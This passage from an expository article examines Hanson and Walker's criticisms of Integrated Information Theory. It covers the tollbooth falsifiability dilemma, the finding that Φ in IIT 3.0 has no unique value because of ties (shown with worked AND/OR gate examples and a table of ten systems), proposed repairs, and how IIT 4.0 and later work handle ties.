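In each case the inference changes while the prediction stays the same, the reverse of the tollbooth case. Hanson assumes that behaviours can be ranked by how much consciousness they indicate, and that a machine capable of one behaviour can also produce any ranked below it. He admits that nobody associates counting to eight with a particular experience, and uses it as a stand-in for more complicated behaviour.

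The counterexample to the second type raises a problem for Hanson's rule. A patient given a paralysing drug without an anaesthetic is disconnected from their muscles in much the way Hanson describes, and may be fully awake. An observer relying on behaviour alone would infer that the patient was unconscious. A theory based on the patient's internal states would give the right answer, but Hanson's rule would count it as falsified.

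His other two counterexamples work because the theories leave out what the machine is doing at a given moment. Most functionalists would include it, since they identify a mental state with the state a machine is in, not with everything it could do. (Hanson puts IIT in the first type, although Φ also depends on the present state.) A theory could also combine the second and third types by considering the machine's connections as well as its inputs and states. None of the three counterexamples would then refute it.

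Hanson's more general argument still applies to such a theory. Putnam pointed out that different machines can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. If a theory assigns two such machines different amounts of consciousness, it fails for the same reason as IIT. Hanson concludes that a scientific theory may use internal data but must never assign different experiences to systems that behave identically. He denies that this is behaviourism, because the theory would derive its predictions independently, from internal data. But that data could not help the theory distinguish systems more finely than behaviour does, even if it changed how the theory reached its predictions. The requirement also rules out group complexity, since two machines that behave identically can have different patterns of transitions and different scores.

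### Computers and the dispute of 2025

A functionalist can hold that the right program would make a computer conscious. Under IIT, consciousness depends on feedback loops, "whether neural or computational", so being made of silicon does not rule a computer out, but clever behaviour is not evidence that it is conscious. Hanson compares this to claiming that the binary code a machine runs, rather than the function its programmers wrote, determines whether it is conscious. His remarks on artificial intelligence in these works are brief. In the 2021 paper, he and Walker call it an especially difficult case because human experience gives no direct guide to what a machine's behaviour indicates. They do not say whether any existing system is conscious.

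The tollbooths soon became part of the wider argument over whether IIT is science. In PAC Lab's *Statement on the IIT Letter*, Brian Odegaard gave his reasons for signing the 2023 open letter against the theory. They included Hanson's conscious and unconscious tollbooths, as well as objections to the theory's axioms and to its proponents' claims in the press. He also said that IIT had motivated experiments he found valuable, and he placed it just within what he considered acceptable.

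In April 2025, Klincewicz and colleagues called IIT unscientific in *Nature Neuroscience*, arguing that nobody can test its core claims. This objection corresponds to the second half of the tollbooth dilemma, but their verdict was stronger than Hanson and Walker's in the 2021 paper, which allowed that an unfalsifiable theory may still be scientific. The dilemma would remain even if a computer could calculate Φ for a whole brain in a second. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a comparison of theories of consciousness, accordingly describes the threat from unfolding as "logical rather than empirical".

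The dilemma is a weaker reason to single out IIT. In his dissertation, Hanson reports that Kleiner and Hoel's reasoning makes every contemporary theory of consciousness either already falsified or unfalsifiable. He lists IIT, global neuronal workspace theory, recurrent processing theory and higher-order thought theory among the falsified theories, and attention schema theory among the unfalsifiable ones. Anyone who uses the argument to call IIT unscientific must either say the same of its main rivals or question the rule that experience must be inferred from behaviour.

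## The finding that Φ has no single value

The tollbooth argument assumes that each machine has a definite Φ. In separate work, Hanson and Walker found that the definition in IIT 3.0 often doesn't give one. They posted the result as a preprint in April 2021, and it is the second chapter of Hanson's dissertation. The 2023 article is a revised version. The finding does not depend on any view of how to infer consciousness from behaviour, and a reader can check it by hand using two logic gates.

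### How ties enter the calculation

The simplified formula for Φ, the smallest difference that any cut makes, leaves out most of the work. IIT 3.0 first describes, for each group of parts, what its present state reveals about the past and the future. Φ measures how much a cut changes that whole description. The calculation takes six searches, one inside another:

1. Take a group of parts in its present state and a candidate cause, meaning any set of parts whose state one step earlier might account for it. Find the way of splitting them that makes the least difference. The size of that difference is the candidate's score, φ ("small phi").
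2. Keep the candidate cause with the highest φ.
3. Keep the candidate effect, one step later, with the highest φ.
4. Give the group the lower of those two scores.
5. Do this for every group, first in the intact system and then under each one-way cut. Φ is the distance between the two descriptions for the cut that changes them least.
6. Repeat everything for every subset of the system, and keep the subset with the highest Φ.

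If two ways of splitting a candidate tie, either can be used, because later calculations use only the score. The choice matters when two causes or two effects tie, because the comparison between the intact and the cut system also uses the winner's probability distribution. This comparison uses the earth mover's distance, which multiplies each amount of probability that has to move by the number of bits that must flip to get it there. Two candidates can have the same φ but different distributions, and the definition does not specify which to keep.

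### The AND gate and the OR gate

Hanson and Walker's example is the two-switch machine from their 2019 paper, in which A is an AND gate, B is an OR gate, and both are now off. IIT starts by treating all four earlier states as equally likely. Because A is off, the earlier state can't have been 11 (both on), so the other three each have a probability of one third. Considering only A's earlier state, or only B's, gives less specific information, but each option has the same score as considering both together.

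| Candidate cause of A being off | Probabilities of 00, 01, 10, 11 | φ |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/6 |
| B alone | 1/3, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A and B together | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/6 |

The three candidate effects also tie, at 1/4, so gate A's score is the lower of the two values, 1/6. To show why the choice matters, Hanson and Walker consider gate A by itself and suppose that a cut destroys all the information its state provides. If they keep "A and B together" as both cause and effect, the cause distribution moves by 1/3 and the effect distribution by 1/2. Multiplying the sum of these by gate A's score gives (1/3 + 1/2) × 1/6 = 5/36. If they keep "A alone" for both, the result is half as much, (1/6 + 1/4) × 1/6 = 5/72.

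The full calculation includes gate B and uses real cuts, which destroy less. Each gate has three tied causes and three tied effects, which give nine combinations, so the pair has 81 possible descriptions. Each of the two cuts leaves nine descriptions. Comparing every intact description with every cut one takes 81 × 9 × 2 = 1,458 comparisons and produces 83 different possible values of Φ, including zero.

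Φ can be zero because a cut leaves some of the tied candidates untouched. Cutting the signal from B to A doesn't change how well A's own earlier state accounts for A being off, or how B's present state affects B's next state. Under a rule of always keeping a gate's own state, the cut therefore changes nothing, and Φ = 0. Under a rule of always keeping the largest candidate, the same cut moves A's cause distribution by 1/6 and B's effect distribution by 1/4. Weighted by the gates' scores, which are also 1/6 and 1/4, these add up to 1/36 + 1/16 = 13/144, or about 0.0903, which is the value PyPhi reports. The rule for ties therefore determines whether IIT 3.0 counts the pair as conscious in this state.

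This also weakens Hanson and Walker's earlier work. In 2019 they used these two gates as their smallest example of a machine with Φ above zero, but in state 00 that result came from how PyPhi breaks ties.

### Ten systems from the literature

PyPhi can be set to keep either the largest or the smallest candidate in a tie. When tied candidates are the same size, it keeps the first one it reaches. Hanson and Walker wrote a modified version, PyPhi-Spectrum, which splits the calculation at every tie and lists the results from all the branches. They estimated that the work needed for even one ordinary calculation of Φ grows as 13 to the power of the number of parts in the system, so they could test only small systems. They chose ten, mostly from published studies.

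| System | Parts | Φ from PyPhi | Possible values | Is zero among them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND and OR gates | 2 | 0.0903 | 83 | Yes |
| Virus in a host cell, full model | 5 | 0.3125 | 12 | No |
| Virus in a host cell, reduced model | 3 | 0.4375 | 4 | No |
| p53–Mdm2 regulatory network | 4 | 0.2153 | 44 | No |
| Photodiode | 2 | 1.0000 | 1 | No |
| Three-bit counter | 3 | 1.7187 | 344 | No |
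| Fission yeast, three-part subsystem | 3 | 0.0903 | 244 | Yes |
| Four noisy AND gates | 4 | 0.1139 | 177 | Yes |
| Majority, OR and two AND gates | 4 | 0.6597 | 321 | No |
| OR, AND and XOR gates | 3 | 1.9167 | 14 | No |

Only the photodiode has a single Φ value. Its two gates copy each other, so each has only one possible cause and one possible effect. Hanson and Walker overlook this exception in their abstract, where they describe all the published values they examined as arbitrary choices among many.

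The yeast result most directly affects published research. A 2017 study co-written by Walker used Φ to find integrated groups of components in a model of the yeast cell cycle, and connected integration with the cell's autonomy. One of these groups had three components and a published Φ of 0.09. PyPhi-Spectrum gave values from 0.00 to 0.83 bits for the same group. If the value were zero, the group would not count as integrated, and there would have been no reason to single it out. Hanson and Walker expected the same problem in the study's two larger groups, of six and eight components, but could not run the calculation for them.

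The three-bit counter is the feedback version of Hanson's tollbooth controller. It has more possible Φ values than any other system in the set, but all of them are above zero. The tollbooth argument requires only that Φ be zero for one machine and not for the other, so it still holds, at least for the one state tested (101, chosen because it ran quickly).

Hanson and Walker also say that the values are spread over much of the available range. They calculated Φ for all 256 possible pairs of on-off gates and found a maximum of 1.5 bits. A typical system in their set has values spanning about half a bit, or a third of that range. Larger systems can exceed 1.5 bits, as two of the PyPhi values in the table do, so the comparison exaggerates the spread for most of the set. The three systems that might have either zero or positive Φ are better evidence, because the choice of value determines whether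 Φ is zero.

### Four proposed repairs

Tononi had acknowledged by 2012 that Φ could be indeterminate for some systems. Hanson and Walker found four suggestions for dealing with ties and applied each one to their ten systems.

Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, who introduced version 3.0 in 2014, kept the largest tied candidate, reasoning that it gives information about more of the system for the same score. This rule gives every system in the table a single, positive Φ. Hanson and Walker attribute that result to their sample, in which most gates have two inputs. Ties are then usually between A, B and the two together, so there is only one largest candidate. They built a counterexample from three majority gates with three inputs each, in which several candidates tie for largest and Φ again has a range of values. They also object that nothing in the theory's axioms favours larger causes. Still,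 the published values were less arbitrary than Hanson and Walker suggest, because a stated rule determined them, even if it was poorly justified.

Krohn and Ostwald (2016), in *Computing Integrated Information*, used IIT's principle that causes should not be multiplied beyond necessity to reach the opposite conclusion. They argued that a cause involving fewer parts is more economical. Hanson and Walker doubt that the principle was meant to apply to the size of a cause. The rule also doesn't resolve the first example, because "A alone" and "B alone" are equally small.

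Krohn and Ostwald also proposed redefining Φ as the difference between the summed φ scores of all the groups before and after a cut. Tied candidates have equal scores, so the choice between them no longer affects Φ. For the AND and OR gates, however, the total is 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12 both before and after the cut, which makes Φ zero. In some systems the total rises, so cutting the system appears to integrate it further. The new definition also discards the distributions, which IIT's proponents need because they identify the shape of the distributions with what an experience is like.

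K. Moon made the remaining proposal in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* (2019). Moon argued that if two causes tie, either could be removed without changing the score, so neither makes a difference and neither should count. For the AND and OR gates, this also gives Φ = 0. Hanson and Walker reject that answer because each gate plainly depends on the other.

The sum and Moon's rule each produce a single value, so both solve the problem of non-uniqueness. Hanson and Walker reject them because the values conflict with their idea of an integrated system. That is a reasonable objection to a measure of integration, especially one that can turn negative, but someone who accepted Moon's reasoning could also accept that the two gates are not integrated in this state.

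### Whether ties get worse in larger systems

In the 2023 article, Hanson and Walker add an argument, absent from the dissertation, that exact ties become more common as systems grow. For a system with n possible states, they count n! candidate causes and at most n⁴ different scores those candidates could have. If there are more candidates than scores, some candidates must tie. Since n!/n⁴ grows without limit, they conclude that large systems must have many ties.

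Both counts are wrong. The figure of n⁴ depends on there being at most n² ways to distribute n equal units of probability over n states. With three states there are ten ways, not nine: three with all the units on one state, six with two units on one state and one on another, and one with a unit on each. With four states there are 35, not 16. The assumption of equal units is also wrong. The AND gate example has four states, so each unit would be a quarter, but the probabilities include thirds.

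The error in counting candidates is more serious. A candidate cause is a set of parts, and the article's appendix counts such sets correctly. A system of N on-off parts has 2ᴺ − 1 non-empty sets of parts. It also has n = 2ᴺ states, so there are n − 1 candidates, far fewer than n!. Even with Hanson and Walker's figure for the scores, the ratio of candidates to scores is (n − 1)/n⁴, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the argument no longer shows that ties must occur.

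Making a system larger does not by itself remove ties. A two-input AND gate that is off has the same three tied causes however many parts the surrounding system has. But a neuron with thousands of inputs of unequal strength is not much like such a gate. Hanson and Walker have established that ties are common in small, symmetrical systems, but how often they would occur in anything like a brain is unknown.

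### From the dissertation to the article

In his dissertation, Hanson described the same results for the ten systems much more harshly. He wrote that the ties "completely" undermine the theory's validity and that its supporters had handled its core ideas unscientifically. He criticised them for relying on PyPhi as a black box and suggested that IIT had become pseudoscience. He also quoted the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's distinction between respectable thinkers, who investigate objections to their views, and cranks, who will not admit that there is a problem.

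In 2023, Hanson and Walker left out Feyerabend and the charge of pseudoscience. They called it undecidable whether the affected systems are conscious under IIT, and asked for experiments to choose among rival measures. They were still severe, describing Φ as ill-defined and repeating Moon's remark that the problem "shakes IIT to the ground". But the change of tone suits the evidence, because a definition that produces a tie needs another rule, which IIT's developers may be able to supply.

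### Ties in IIT 4.0 and later work

By the time Hanson and Walker's article appeared, IIT's proponents had published rules for handling ties. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) discuss ties in an appendix to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, where they cite Hanson and Walker's preprint. The four repairs Hanson and Walker list do not include these rules.

Version 4.0 drops the earth mover's distance. Its φₛ, which the theory uses to identify which system is conscious, measures how much the least damaging cut reduces a system's power over its own states. Φ is now the sum of the φ scores of the system's "distinctions" (groups of parts, each with its best cause and effect) and of the "relations" among them, which arise where those causes and effects overlap. The choice between tied causes still matters because it changes the overlaps and therefore the sum.

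To settle ties, Albantakis and colleagues use the principle of maximal existence, which holds that "what exists is what exists the most." If two causes of a group tie, they keep the one that gives the whole system the higher Φ, usually the larger one because it overlaps with more of the others. If the whole system has several equally good cause or effect states, they keep the one with the highest φₛ and then, if necessary, the highest Φ. The 2023 journal version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* adds a similar rule for tied cuts. When overlapping systems tie for the highest φₛ, however, Albantakis and colleagues exclude all of them and choose the next best untied system, an approach close to Moon's.

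This answers the complaint that Φ has no single value, because any finite list of options has a highest value, even if several options share it. The new formulas also give a definite answer for the AND and OR gates in state 00. Because A is off, the AND gate will stay off whatever B sends it. Cutting the signal from B to A therefore doesn't change the next state, so φₛ is zero and the pair does not form a conscious system. Hanson and Walker had treated zero as the wrong answer for this machine. A defender of version 4.0 can reply that the measure applies to the present state, in which the signal does nothing.

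Two doubts remain. First, Hanson and Walker had argued that choosing among the values would take at least one extra postulate, and the principle of maximal existence fits that description. Albantakis and colleagues offer it as a good explanation of why a system has the causes and effects it has, and do not list it among the axioms about experience. Second, two choices might give the same highest Φ but different structures, and in IIT the structure determines what the experience is like. Albantakis and colleagues say that in general such structures would be identical from the system's own point of view, but their appendix contains no proof of this.

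Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, translated the definitions of version 4.0 into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The translation confirms that a group's best cause and effect need not be unique, and that Φ can depend on the choice. Mayeux therefore works with Φmax, the highest value over all choices. The paper also studies rings of on-off units in which each unit turns on if an odd number of units are on among itself and its next two neighbours. For every ring of eight or more units, except multiples of three, Mayeux proved that the whole ring has a higher φₛ than any part of it, in every state. In these rings, therefore, no tie can arise over which system is conscious. With every unit on, a ring of 20 has a Φ above 26 million no matter how one breaks the ties between causes and effects, so those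 ties may change the exact value but do not make it uncertain whether the ring is conscious.

Mayeux's proofs use the 2023 definitions, and proponents have since revised the measure again. Under the version described in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026), φₛ can be zero in a deterministic system even when every cut would change its behaviour. The revised measure depends partly on how surprising a state is, and a state that was certain to occur is not surprising at all. The tollbooth circuits and Mayeux's rings are both deterministic, so whether they count as conscious may depend on the version used.

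More broadly, Hanson and Walker noted that versions 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 each used a different measure of the difference between probability distributions, and they could not see how facts about what experience is like would favour one over another. Albantakis and colleagues answered that their new measure was the only one consistent with the theory's postulates, a claim that the later revision makes harder to maintain. Barrett and colleagues likewise say that proponents would still have to prove that no other formula fits the same axioms, even if they solved the separate problem of systems whose behaviour depends on earlier states.
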